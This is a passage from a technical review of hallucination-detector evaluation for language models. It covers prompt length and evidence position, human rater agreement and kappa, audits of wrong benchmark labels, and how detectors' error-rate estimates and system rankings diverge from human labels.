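In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026) avoided these problems by changing only the length. They gave five open models the same claims and evidence, but surrounded the evidence with irrelevant text from the Wikipedia article on llamas. The whole prompt was about 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 or 16,000 tokens long, and the evidence appeared at eleven positions from start to finish.

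Accuracy generally fell as the prompt grew, and it was lower when the evidence was in the middle than when it was near the beginning or end. On the FEVEROUS dataset, Qwen2.5 7B judged 82 percent of claims correctly when given only the evidence and 62 percent when given no evidence. With the evidence in the middle of 16,000 tokens, its accuracy was 52 percent, about the same as guessing, since half the claims were true. The larger and newer Qwen3 32B scored 82 percent on the evidence alone and between 76 and 83 percent with the evidence in the middle, depending on the prompt's length.

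The extra errors may not all be false positives. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy was 51 or 52 percent at most of the middle positions in the longest prompt, which would happen if it gave nearly every claim the same verdict. Nearly all the true claims would be false positives if that verdict was "refuted", but almost none would be if it was "supported". The published results for long prompts don't distinguish between these cases.

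Cutting out irrelevant text helps some detectors. *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)* (2025) tested detectors on answers about scientific papers, first with the full paper and then with only the relevant passages. On the English data, the shorter input raised HDM2's F1 by 0.118 but lowered FAVA's by 0.026. A program that selects passages can also omit one that the claim depends on. For example, claim A, "the colony shrank by a quarter", depends on two bird counts, and the program may find only one.

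Search-based detectors may also find conflicting sources, for instance if one web page has the 2024 count and another has only the 2019 one. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) varied the order of correct and conflicting evidence in a question-answering test. Some models, including Qwen3 8B, did notably better when the correct evidence came first. Models trained to reason before answering were generally less sensitive to the order, and o3-mini was the most stable. A judge checking claims may well respond similarly, but the test did not cover that task.

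### Missing conversation

A claim can also lose its meaning when a program extracts it from a conversation. For example, "It has shrunk by a quarter since then" is clear after a question about a seabird colony in 2019. Without the question, a judge can't tell what "it" and "then" refer to, and has little basis for any verdict except "unsupported".

Many test sets contain claims that are unclear without context. Before their main experiments, Seo and colleagues had a language model read claims from 14 datasets without any context and remove those that seemed ambiguous or impossible to verify. It removed about 42 percent, including "This is not considered overpopulation", with no indication of what "this" refers to. The filter was deliberately strict, so the true share is probably lower. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) varies the context given to models. They receive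 the claim alone, then with the date on which its evidence was collected, and then with the original question and the full response as well. The last version is closest to what a detector in a chatbot could use.

### The prompt behind the answer

Detectors that measure a model's confidence also depend on how the user asks the question. Asking the model to reason step by step, a common technique, usually makes its answers more accurate. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) examines how this technique affects detection.

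On a set of multiple-choice science questions, step-by-step reasoning raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 90.5 to 97.7 percent and cut the entropy of its answers by 72 percent. An entropy threshold chosen before the change would then flag far fewer answers, giving fewer false positives but missing more of the remaining errors. Lowering the threshold could compensate for the fall in entropy, but not for the fall in AUROC from 0.86 to 0.77, which means that the probabilities had become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

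The reasoning may not have made the errors harder to detect, however. It reduced the number of wrong answers from about 111 to 27, and it may have corrected the uncertain ones, which were easiest to detect. The remaining 27 could have been confident mistakes even without the reasoning. An AUROC based on so few errors is also imprecise.

The main experiments covered eight detectors, four models, four datasets, three styles of step-by-step prompt and two ways of labelling the answers. AUROC fell in 440 of the 768 combinations, or 57 percent. About half would fall by chance if the prompts had no effect, so the overall effect is modest. The effect varied by detector. AUROC fell in 68 of 96 combinations for the version of SelfCheckGPT that uses an LLM judge, 64 for perplexity and 48 for EigenScore.

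Reasoning can mislead a detector that asks the model how certain it is. In one example, a model asked for the actor Walter Matthau's first film gave a wrong answer and added that it was relying on "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia". Its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. When the researchers sampled the answer repeatedly, the correct film still appeared occasionally, which gave a detector based on disagreement between samples some evidence of the error.

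The wording and tone of a request can change which questions a model gets wrong. Simhi and colleagues asked trivia questions in two settings, one in the voice of a child and the other in a story about two students. Of the questions a model got wrong in either setting, it got only 30 to 50 percent wrong in both.

A prompt that warns a model not to invent things can make its output look more faithful simply because the model refuses to answer. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) reports that such instructions pushed most models towards near-perfect faithfulness scores, but that ChatGPT-5-mini's high scores in complex contexts came from refusals. A refusal contains no claims to flag, so a low flag rate after adding such a warning is weak evidence of either the model's accuracy or the detector's.

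### What recalibration can repair

If a new prompt has only shifted a detector's scores, recalibration can correct the shift. The developer collects answers produced under the new prompt, has people label them, and picks a new threshold. Old labels are not enough, because a new prompt changes the answers as well as the scores.

The threshold depends on the mix of right and wrong answers in that sample. Simhi and colleagues chose their thresholds on equal numbers of each, but found that the natural mix, which had fewer wrong answers, gave a lower certainty threshold. With the lower threshold, fewer correct answers were classed as uncertain, but more wrong ones passed as certain. Calibrating on a balanced sample should therefore produce more false positives in use than calibrating on ordinary traffic.

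For a yes-or-no judge, the equivalent is choosing between prompts. On 1,000 answers like those in RAGTruth, Chen and colleagues' optimised prompt would catch about 20 more hallucinations than the original and wrongly flag about 129 more correct answers. It is the better choice only if missing a hallucination is more than about six and a half times as bad as flagging a correct answer.

Changing the threshold cannot make up for information that the detector did not use. If a judge overlooks evidence in the middle of a long prompt, it is better to move the evidence to the beginning or end, or to remove the text around it. If a claim is missing its subject, the judge needs the question that came before it. The detector ReDeEP ran out of memory on 14 to 22 percent of the TRIVIA+ test answers because their sources were too long. Chen and colleagues gave each of those answers a default score of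 0.5, so they all receive the same verdict at any threshold.

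## How far human raters agree, and how many labels are wrong

A benchmark counts a false positive when a detector flags a claim that is labeled correct. The labels usually come from people, who overlook errors, misread sources and disagree about borderline cases, so a flag counted as a false positive may have caught a real error.

Even a few wrong labels can distort a detector's results. Suppose a test contains 1,000 claims, of which 100 are hallucinated, and 5 percent of the labels in each group are wrong. Then 5 hallucinated claims are labeled correct, and 45 of the 900 correct claims are labeled hallucinated. A perfect detector flags exactly the 100 hallucinated claims, so its score includes 5 false positives and 45 misses. Its measured precision is 95 percent, but its measured recall is only 68 percent (95 of 140). The same label errors can raise a worse detector's score, because flagging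 any of those 45 correct claims counts as a hit.

### Raw agreement and agreement beyond chance

To estimate how reliable labels are, researchers usually have two people label the same items. Raw agreement is the share of items to which both gave the same label. It can be high by chance if nearly all the items belong to one class, so many papers also report Cohen's kappa. *MISHAP-Bench* (2026), a test of models that process audio, gives the formula for labels of "grounded" and "hallucinated":

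κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater kept their overall share of flags but placed them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two people label 100 claims, first from a set with few hallucinations and then from a set with many.

| | Few hallucinations | Many hallucinations |
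|---|---|---|
| Claims each rater flags | 10 | 50 |
| Claims both flag | 6 | 46 |
| Claims both pass | 86 | 46 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.1² + 0.9² = 82% | 0.5² + 0.5² = 50% |
| Kappa | 0.56 | 0.84 |

Treating the first rater's labels as the benchmark and the second rater as the detector gives a precision of 60 percent on the first set and 92 percent on the second, a difference that raw agreement does not show.

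When one label dominates, a handful of items can determine kappa. In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, two raters scored 110 chatbot answers to patients' questions. On each of two clinical scales, they gave the same score 98.2 percent of the time, disagreeing on only two answers. Yet weighted kappa, a version for graded scores, was 0.49, with a confidence interval from about 0 to 1. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal text, reports a kappa of −0.11 for one set of ratings despite 78.6 percent raw agreement. A low kappa is therefore weak evidence that the raters were careless when most items have the same label.

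### Expert raters in medicine and law

Raters can agree on most claims but disagree about which ones are unsupported, as in the largest medical example. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) had 25 clinicians check 13,290 statements from summaries of hospital stays against the patients' records. Three clinicians labelled each statement as supported, not supported or not addressed, which took 1,618 hours. For short claims from summaries written by a language model, agreement was 88.5 percent. Among the claims that at least one clinician had marked "not supported", it was 34.0 percent.

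Agreement had to drop somewhat, because this selection leaves out every claim that all three clinicians accepted. When three people split two to one, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, or 33 percent. The 34 percent figure therefore suggests that the clinicians split two to one on most of these claims and rarely all called the same claim unsupported. A detector tested against any one clinician's labels would have appeared to make many false positives that another clinician would have judged correct.

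The clinicians agreed less about doctor-written summaries, with 73.3 percent agreement on short claims. The doctors had drawn on conversations and on notes missing from the dataset, so the raters often had to judge statements that the available records didn't cover.

In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness when two clinicians checked 46 medical summaries. Hallucinated sentences were rare, and the clinicians agreed less about which sentences were hallucinated than about which documents contained a hallucination.

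Agreement can be much higher. In *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, raters looked for hallucinations in 1,876 answers from seven models and initially disagreed about only 81 (kappa 0.906). They labelled whole answers, 37 percent of which contained a hallucination, so the setting is closer to the right-hand column of the table above than to the left.

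Legal studies fall in between. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a test of AI tools for legal research, reports 85.4 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.77 on whether answers were correct, incomplete or hallucinated. *Place Matters* (2025), which compared models' answers about the law in Los Angeles, London and Sydney, reports a kappa of 0.66 on 201 items that two people labelled. Hallucinations were common in both studies (45 to 61 percent in *Place Matters*, depending on the city), so these figures don't show how well lawyers would agree about the occasional error in mostly accurate text.

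### Clear and disputed hallucinations in FaithBench

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to record disagreement between annotators in *FaithBench*. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked errors in 660 summaries by ten models. They could label a passage "unwanted" (a clear and harmful hallucination), "benign" (unsupported by the source but true or sensible enough for a reader to accept) or "questionable" (people may disagree about it). A summary with no marked passages was "consistent". Claim B in the island example, "the island lies in the Irish Sea", would be benign.

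Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but allows for more than two raters. Alpha was 0.75 for distinguishing consistent summaries from unwanted ones. It fell to 0.68 when they grouped benign summaries with consistent ones, and to 0.58 when they added "questionable" as a third category. Before the annotators discussed their disagreements, alpha had been as low as 0, which Bao and colleagues take as a sign that even experienced people miss hallucinations. Discussion can also raise agreement because some annotators persuade others, although the team encouraged them to stand by their own judgments.

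These figures should be lower than those for ordinary summaries, because the team chose source texts on which popular detectors had disagreed. But a detector's measured error rate also depends most on the labels in such cases.

The measured hallucination rate depends heavily on whether benign additions count. Of the summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, 49 percent contained an unwanted hallucination. The share rises to 62 percent if questionable summaries are included, and to 84 percent if benign ones are too. When Bao and colleagues scored detectors, they counted only unwanted and questionable summaries as hallucinated. Flagging a benign summary was therefore counted as a false positive, even though the annotators agreed that the source did not fully support it.

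Some disagreements between annotators seem to come from careless reading rather than real ambiguity. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) re-examined a summary in which the golfer Camilo Villegas tied a record "by scoring two holes-in-one". Two of four FaithBench annotators had called the sentence questionable and one had called it benign. In the source, the record was for five holes-in-one by all the players that day, so the sentence was wrong.

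### An audit of 1,749 labels

Seo and colleagues checked how many labels were wrong in a sample from 14 published datasets. They had already removed claims that were unclear without context and balanced the sample between supported and unsupported claims. The audit then had four steps:

1. Four language models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged all 1,749 claims. At least one model disputed the human label in about 40 percent of cases.
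2. Three LLM judges examined the reasoning behind the disputed verdicts, looking for gaps and faulty logic. The reasoning passed all three judges in 344 cases.
3. Two of the paper's authors read each of the 344 cases and answered two questions: whether the model's reasoning was correct, and whether anything in the case was debatable. This took about four minutes per case. They agreed on 52.4 percent of the cases.
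4. The team went back over cases where the two had differed, to separate slips from genuine ambiguity.

The final count was 117 wrong labels (6.7 percent of the sample), 159 ambiguous cases (9.1 percent) and 68 cases where the model was wrong. So when a model's answer contradicted a label and its reasoning looked sound, the model was clearly wrong only one time in five.

The team sorted the ambiguous cases by their main cause.

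| Kind of ambiguity | Share | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The source is incomplete or refers to something only indirectly |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | A word or sentence has more than one reasonable meaning |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | The claim follows only with a fact that the source does not contain |
| Numerical | 10.1% | The verdict depends on how much rounding is acceptable |
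| Other | 2.5% | |

In one case from a news dataset, a model treated "Red Devils" and "United" as the same football club, Manchester United, and accepted the claim. An annotator who didn't know the nickname "Red Devils" could reasonably reject it. In the island example, if the 2024 count were 310 instead of 309, the decline would be 24.8 percent, and raters would have to decide whether that is close enough to support Claim A, "the colony shrank by a quarter".

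### Which way the wrong labels ran

The paper does not report how many of the 117 wrong labels were too harsh and how many too lenient, but its counts limit both numbers. The sample began with 876 claims labelled supported and 873 labelled unsupported. After the audit, there were about 897 supported and 693 unsupported. Removing ambiguous cases can only shrink a group, so the supported group must have grown through corrections. Corrections added at least 21 more claims to it than they removed, so at least 69 of the 117 wrong labels were on supported claims labelled unsupported, and at most 48 were on unsupported claims labelled supported.

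The harsh labels were especially common in one set of news summaries, AggreFact-CNN. At least 15 of its 47 "unsupported" labels were wrong.

These harsh labels hide real false positives, because a detector that wrongly flags such a claim is scored as having caught a hallucination. A detector that correctly passes the claim is scored as having missed one. Only the lenient labels, at most 48, could make a correct flag count as a false positive. Wrong labels are therefore a poor explanation for most of the false positives in this sample.

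Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous cases also changed the ranking of detectors. MiniCheck, the small specialised model, fell from second place to fifth. Its macro F1 rose from 73.4 to 81.2, but o1's rose from 72.7 to 85.4.

The design of the audit may have contributed to this. Seo and colleagues checked only the labels that a language model had disagreed with, so the corrections favour detectors that judge as those models do. The team left the four models out of the ranking, but o1 is closely related to o3-mini. The annotators also read a model's reasoning before deciding, which could have swayed them.

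The audit could not find errors that people and models share. If an annotator and all four models overlooked the same wrong date, nobody inspected the label. The team's early checks suggested that few problems remained among the other 1,405 claims, but it did not review them all. The team also warns against applying its combined figure of 16 percent to the original datasets, because it filtered and balanced the sample first.

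### Labels that are too lenient

A second audit, *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026), found errors in the opposite direction. It studied labels for whole summaries. Under the usual rule, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful, but the researchers suspected that raters go by their overall impression and accept a summary if most of it is right.

Five open models labeled every sentence, and the labels were combined in two ways, by minimum and by average. The minimum follows the strict rule, so a summary with two good sentences and one bad one scores 0, while its average is 0.67. The published labels matched the average better than the minimum for all five models on two of four benchmarks, and for three of the five models on the other two. The clearest result came from HaluEval, but Ding and colleagues list ChatGPT, not people, as that benchmark's annotator. The evidence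 that human raters average is therefore weaker than the paper's title implies.

The paper's manual check is more persuasive. The researchers looked for summaries that the benchmark labelled faithful but that contained a sentence flagged by all five models. In AggreFact-Other, a mixed set drawn from the same collection as most of Seo and colleagues' datasets, 40 percent of the summaries labelled faithful contained such a sentence. An annotator reviewed 28 of the flagged sentences and confirmed that 22 were unfaithful. If that rate holds across all the flagged summaries, about 30 percent of the faithful labels in this set are wrong. In AggreFact-CNN, the annotator confirmed 10 of 13 flagged sentences, but only 2 percent of the summaries labelled faithful contained one.

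If a detector correctly flagged such a summary, the flag would count as a false positive. Some apparent false positives on long texts with a single label are therefore correct.

The two audits are compatible because each was suited to finding a different kind of error. Zhang and colleagues reviewed only "faithful" labels, so they could find only labels that were too lenient. Seo and colleagues used models that tended to rate doubtful claims as supported, so their audit was more likely to flag labels that were too harsh. Neither audit gives an overall error rate for human labels, and the difference between 2 and 40 percent suggests that no single rate would apply to every dataset.

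### Labels from several annotators, and from a model

Using more annotators makes labels more accurate, but less so than if their mistakes were unrelated. For TRIVIA+, the set of answers about long source texts, Chen and colleagues trained 18 annotators in two rounds and then measured their accuracy. A single annotator was right about 77 percent of the time, and when two agreed, they were right 89 percent of the time.

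If two annotators chose between two labels and their errors were independent, both would be right 59 percent of the time (0.77²) and both wrong 5 percent of the time (0.23²). When they agreed, they would be right about 92 percent of the time. TRIVIA+ has four labels, so two wrong answers would match less often, and the labels they agreed on should be right even more often. The actual figure is lower, which suggests that some sentences mislead annotators in the same way.

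The team therefore collected more labels. In the first round, two people labelled each sentence, and up to four more did so if the first two disagreed. Before the second round, the team removed several weak annotators, and three people then labelled each sentence. The team identified the weak annotators with the Dawid–Skene model, which estimates each person's error rate from the pattern of disagreements.

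Many researchers avoid the expense of human labelling by having a language model write the labels. Chen and colleagues tested how this affects detectors' scores. They labelled TRIVIA+ with an LLM judge, whose labels matched the human ones only 74.9 percent of the time, and scored four detectors against both sets.

| Detector | F1 on the judge's labels | F1 on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge with three worked examples | 0.93 | 0.69 |
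| LLM judge with an optimised prompt | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The labels apparently came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model used in the top two detectors, with a simpler prompt, so those detectors' scores largely measure the model's agreement with itself. If the model wrongly labels a true paraphrase as a hallucination and later flags it again as a detector, the false positive is counted as a correct detection. Mistral, a different model, gained much less.

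Random label errors lower detectors' scores instead. When the team flipped 15 percent of the human labels at random, every detector's F1 score fell to between 0.61 and 0.62. A high score on machine-written labels is therefore hard to interpret unless the detector and the labeller are clearly different. This applies to benchmarks such as OpenHalDet, whose labels come from GPT-4o-mini.

### Disagreement about which words are wrong

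The Mu-SHROOM annotators also sometimes disagreed about how much of the text an error covered. About eleven people marked each of the 154 English texts that Belikova and Rykov analysed. When two annotators had both marked words in a text, but not exactly the same words, one person's markings lay inside the other's 22.3 percent of the time.

The researchers scored each annotator against the majority of the others. The average F1 was 0.29 when boundaries had to match exactly and 0.65 when scored character by character. The averages fell to 0.07 and 0.57 when the reference included every character that any of the others had marked.

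A detector with a character-level F1 of 0.65 on these texts would therefore match the majority about as well as a typical annotator does. Many of its false-positive characters would be in words that some annotators had also marked.

### Removing unclear cases or keeping the disagreement

Seo and colleagues removed the 159 ambiguous cases from their main test, which makes comparisons between detectors more stable. Two of the strongest models in the study, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave the same verdict on 85 percent of the remaining claims but on only 69 percent of the ambiguous ones.

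But a detector in use can't skip the unclear cases, and they may be more common than clear errors. Ding and colleagues labelled 2,044 sentences from summaries and created a class for those that follow from the source only with outside knowledge. One such sentence called a golfer a Masters winner when the source said only that he had worn the green jacket. About 9 percent of the sentences belonged to this class. For GPT-5, a 2025 model, 6 percent of sentences were unfaithful and 16 percent were unclear for any reason. A test without the unclear sentences would leave out most of those users might argue about, so it would probably understate how often users dispute a flag.

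Another approach is to keep every rater's answer and use the share of raters who reject a claim as the target. If three of ten people reject a claim, the target is 0.3, and a detector that gives it a hallucination score of 0.3 does better than one that gives 0 or 1. Mu-SHROOM allows this because it keeps each annotator's markings.

At four minutes per judgment, having ten raters judge each of Seo and colleagues' 1,749 claims would take about 1,170 hours in total. Disagreement among the raters also reflects both real ambiguity and carelessness. The TRIVIA+ annotators were wrong 23 percent of the time when working alone, so two dissenters out of ten may just have made mistakes.

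Researchers who are ranking detectors can reasonably remove the unclear cases if they report the results on them separately, but an estimate of the false positive rate in use has to include them. When the doubt comes from missing knowledge, Ding and colleagues' class is more useful than a vote, because it records the reason for the doubt and requires annotators to cite a web page that supports the claim. Votes are better suited to ambiguous wording and to deciding where an error begins and ends, because no outside evidence would settle those questions.

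## How closely detectors match human raters

Human labels contain errors, but researchers use them as the main standard for judging detectors. How closely a detector has to match them depends on its purpose. An editor needs a detector to flag the same claims a careful reader would. A company tracking its chatbot's error rate needs only the total number of errors to be right, and a researcher comparing several models needs only to rank them correctly.

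A detector can estimate a model's error rate well but identify individual hallucinations badly. Suppose raters find 20 hallucinations among a model's 100 claims, and a detector flags 20 claims, but only 10 of those are among the raters' 20. Its estimate of the error rate is right, although half its flags are wrong. Another detector might overstate every model's error rate by 10 percentage points but still rank the models correctly.

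### Agreement on single claims

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested six kinds of detector on four datasets and 37 language models. Two of the datasets, Begin and HaluEval, came with labels for each response. The table shows how well five detectors agreed with those labels. CMU, TC and WoW are parts of Begin, which contains replies in conversations based on a supplied text.

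| Detector | CMU | TC | WoW | HaluEval dialogue | HaluEval questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as a judge | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Critic (entailment model trained on dialogue) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Q² (compares answers to generated questions) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| K-BertScore (similarity in meaning to the source) | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
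| UniEval (trained consistency model) | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

GPT-4 was the most consistent detector, while Critic did well on Begin but no better than guessing on HaluEval. GPT-4's lead over Q² is hard to interpret because the scores for GPT-4 and Critic are F1 averages weighted by class size, and the others are areas under the precision-recall curve. Begin's results are better evidence about human raters, because HaluEval's labels apparently came from ChatGPT.

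On the CMU and TC data, UniEval and K-BertScore overlapped heavily with each other and with the better detectors, but only because both flagged every response, including the correct ones, and most responses in those datasets were hallucinated. Kulkarni and colleagues call this a "mirage" of success.

Stronger detectors also disagree about which claims to flag. Godbole and Jia compared GPT-4-turbo with the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck, whose average balanced accuracies were 76.2 and 77.4 percent. On 5 of 14 datasets, both detectors flagged fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them flagged. The share was below 65 percent on 9 of the 14. The overlap was smaller where unsupported claims were rare, as they are in most ordinary use.

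The two detectors can also differ in the kind of mistake they make. On a set of long answers called ExpertQA, both had a balanced accuracy of about 60 percent. GPT-4-turbo wrongly flagged 32 percent of the supported claims and caught 53 percent of the unsupported ones. MiniCheck wrongly flagged 47 percent and caught 67 percent.

### How equally accurate detectors err in opposite directions

These differences affect any error rate that a detector is used to estimate. With recall r, false positive rate f and true hallucination rate b, a detector flags a share rb + f(1 − b) of all claims. Subtracting b gives the error in the estimated rate:

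f(1 − b) − (1 − r)b.

The first term is the share of all claims that the detector wrongly flags, and the second is the share it misses. The estimate is right when the two are equal, even if both are large.

The clearest example comes from TofuEval-MediaSum, a set of dialogue summaries by six systems. Human raters labeled about 19.5 percent of the claims as unsupported. The table compares GPT-4-turbo with a small MiniCheck model built on RoBERTa. The first three rows come from Godbole and Jia's results, and the rest are calculated with the formula.

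| | GPT-4-turbo | MiniCheck-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 68.5% | 68.8% |
| Recall | 40.7% | 62.7% |
| False positive rate | 3.7% | 25.1% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all claims | 3.0% | 20.2% |
| Misses, as a share of all claims | 11.6% | 7.3% |
| Estimated hallucination rate | 10.9% | 32.4% |

GPT-4-turbo's estimate of the hallucination rate is about half the true rate because its missed hallucinations far outnumber its false positives. MiniCheck-RoBERTa overestimates the rate because it produces more false positives than misses. The published estimates for the six individual systems fit this pattern. Rates based on human labels were between 18.6 and 20.4 percent, while GPT-4-turbo's estimates ranged from 6.3 to 12.7 percent and MiniCheck-RoBERTa's from 29.7 to 35.6 percent.

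Detectors differ more from human raters on whole summaries, because a single flagged claim makes a summary count as unfaithful. For one system, the error rate was 49 percent based on human labels, 19 percent based on GPT-4-turbo, and 79 percent based on MiniCheck-RoBERTa.

A detector can also underestimate errors on one dataset and overestimate them on another. On the MediaSum half of TofuEval, GPT-3.5-turbo underestimated every system's claim-level error rate by 1 to 6 points. On the MeetingBank half, it overestimated every system's rate by 10 to 21 points.

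Even on one kind of text, the error in a detector's estimate depends on how often the system being checked hallucinates. The formula equals zero, meaning the estimate is right, when b = f / (f + 1 − r). On MediaSum, this break-even rate is about 6 percent when GPT-4-turbo is the detector and 40 percent when MiniCheck-RoBERTa is. A detector overestimates the rate for any system that hallucinates less often than the detector's break-even rate. So if r and f stay the same, a detector that was right about an old, error-prone model will overestimate the rate for a better one.

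### Whether detectors rank systems correctly

A biased detector can still rank systems correctly if it treats them all alike. Suppose two systems have true hallucination rates b₁ and b₂, and the detector has the same r and f for both. Its estimates then differ by

(r − f)(b₁ − b₂).

The measured difference has the same sign as the true difference whenever r is larger than f, so the order is right. But it is smaller, because the true difference is multiplied by r − f. This factor equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, which is about 0.37 for both detectors in the table above. A true gap of 10 points would appear as less than 4 points and would be harder to distinguish from chance.

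A detector can rank systems in the wrong order if it overstates some systems' error rates more than others'. Godbole and Jia found signs of this difference on RAGTruth's recent news summaries. GPT-4-turbo overstated the lowest error rate among the smaller models by 7.3 points and the lowest among the larger models by 0.8. Comparing a small model with a large one would then exaggerate the large model's advantage.

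Godbole and Jia tested how well detectors rank systems. For every pair of systems in eight datasets, they checked whether the error rates differed significantly, first by human labels and then by the detector's. A detector was wrong on a pair if it missed a significant difference or found one where the human labels showed none. GPT-4-turbo was wrong on 26 percent of the pairs on average, and the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck on 20 percent. No detector found a significant difference in the opposite direction from the human labels.

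On TofuEval, detectors reported differences between systems that were absent from the human labels and missed others that were present. Each half of the benchmark, MediaSum and MeetingBank, has six systems, which form 15 pairs. On MediaSum, the human labels showed no significant differences between systems, but GPT-4-turbo found five. On MeetingBank, the human labels showed five, of which GPT-4-turbo found two and MiniCheck none. A program that gave every system the same error rate would get a perfect score on MediaSum, so a low share of wrong pairs is weak evidence that a detector ranks systems well.

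Kendall's tau measures how closely a detector's ranking of systems matches the human ranking, from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Averaged over six datasets, it was 0.84 for GPT-4-turbo, 0.80 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.67 for the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck. With six systems per dataset, 0.84 corresponds to about one pair in the wrong order and 0.67 to two or three, though many of these pairs were nearly tied. GPT-3.5-turbo ranked systems better than MiniCheck even though its balanced accuracy on single claims was more than four points lower. Six systems per dataset are too few to put much weight on this result, but balanced accuracy alone isn't enough to choose a detector for comparing models.

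Rankings can also depend on how a detector treats refusals. In the data from Kulkarni and colleagues, two versions of Google's Gemma model, which tended not to answer, often scored poorly on K-BertScore but well with Critic and GPT-4. A refusal has little in common with a reference text, so K-BertScore gives it a low score, but it contains nothing false.

### Correcting an estimated error rate

If r and f are known, the true rate can be worked out from the share of claims flagged, q:

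b = (q − f) / (r − f).

Godbole and Jia tried this correction on RAGTruth with the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck. They used human labels for one system to correct the estimates for the other five, and repeated this for each system in turn. They also tried two ways of choosing a new threshold. The table gives the average size of the error in the estimated rate, in percentage points.

| Data | No correction | Formula | Threshold that gives the right total | Threshold with the best balanced accuracy |
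|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/DM) | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Data turned into text | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

The formula is exact only if the values for recall (r) and the false positive rate (f) are exact. Suppose a detector has a recall of 0.41 and a false positive rate of 0.04, and flags 11 percent of claims. The formula then gives a true hallucination rate of 19 percent. If recall is wrongly estimated as 0.25 from the labelled sample, the formula gives 33 percent. Such errors are likely when the labelled system rarely hallucinates, because recall is then estimated from only a few examples. When Godbole and Jia used only the most accurate system for calibration, the average error on the CNN/DM summaries rose from 4.5 points to 65.6.

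Choosing the threshold with the best balanced accuracy made every estimate worse. Balanced accuracy gives the few hallucinated claims as much weight as the many correct ones, so the threshold that maximises it can produce many false positives. The threshold that gave the right total for one system worked best for the others. With that threshold, wrong flags and misses cancel out, which helps someone who needs an error rate but not necessarily an editor who has to act on each flag.

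### When word overlap replaces the raters

Many studies of detectors skip human raters and label answers by their word overlap with a reference answer. The usual measure is ROUGE-L, an F1 score computed from the length of the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Studies commonly label an answer hallucinated if it scores below 0.3.

Suppose the reference answer is "309" and a model replies "The colony had 309 nesting pairs in 2024". One of the reply's eight words matches, so precision is 1/8, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.22. The rule labels this correct answer a hallucination. With a one-word reference, any correct answer of six or more words fails in the same way. If the reference is "309 pairs" and the model replies "390 pairs", F1 is 0.5 and the wrong answer passes.

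*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) compared this rule with human judgment. Three people labelled each of 200 answers from a Mistral model to real Google queries, and their labels agreed well (kappa 0.80). GPT-4o-mini also judged the answers against the references. The published precision, recall and agreement imply the following counts.

| | Hallucinated answers flagged (of 70) | Correct answers flagged (of 130) | Precision |
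|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L below 0.3 | 67 | 100 | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini as a judge | 67 | 24 | 74% |

Both methods caught the same number of hallucinations, but the ROUGE overlap rule wrongly flagged 77 percent of the correct answers, while the judge wrongly flagged 18 percent. These figures contradict a passage in the paper that describes ROUGE as having high precision. Both rates would be lower on ordinary answers, because the team deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. The team recruited friends and acquaintances as volunteer raters, but rating answers to short factual questions takes little expertise when reference answers are available.

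If the labels are systematically wrong, a detector can score well by predicting the mistakes. Janiak and colleagues tested six detectors with two small models on three sets of questions, scoring them once against ROUGE labels and once against GPT-4o-mini labels. The table gives the average AUROC over the three sets for three of the detectors.

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge's labels | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge's labels |
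|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| EigenScore | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.66 |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 45.9 percent, comes from perplexity with Mistral on the Google queries, where AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. That percentage is the drop divided by the lower score; measured from the original score, the drop is 31 percent. This is still severe, because the detector lost about three quarters of its margin over chance. But it is the largest drop in 36 comparisons, and some detectors scored higher with the judge's labels, including perplexity and semantic entropy for Llama on trivia questions.

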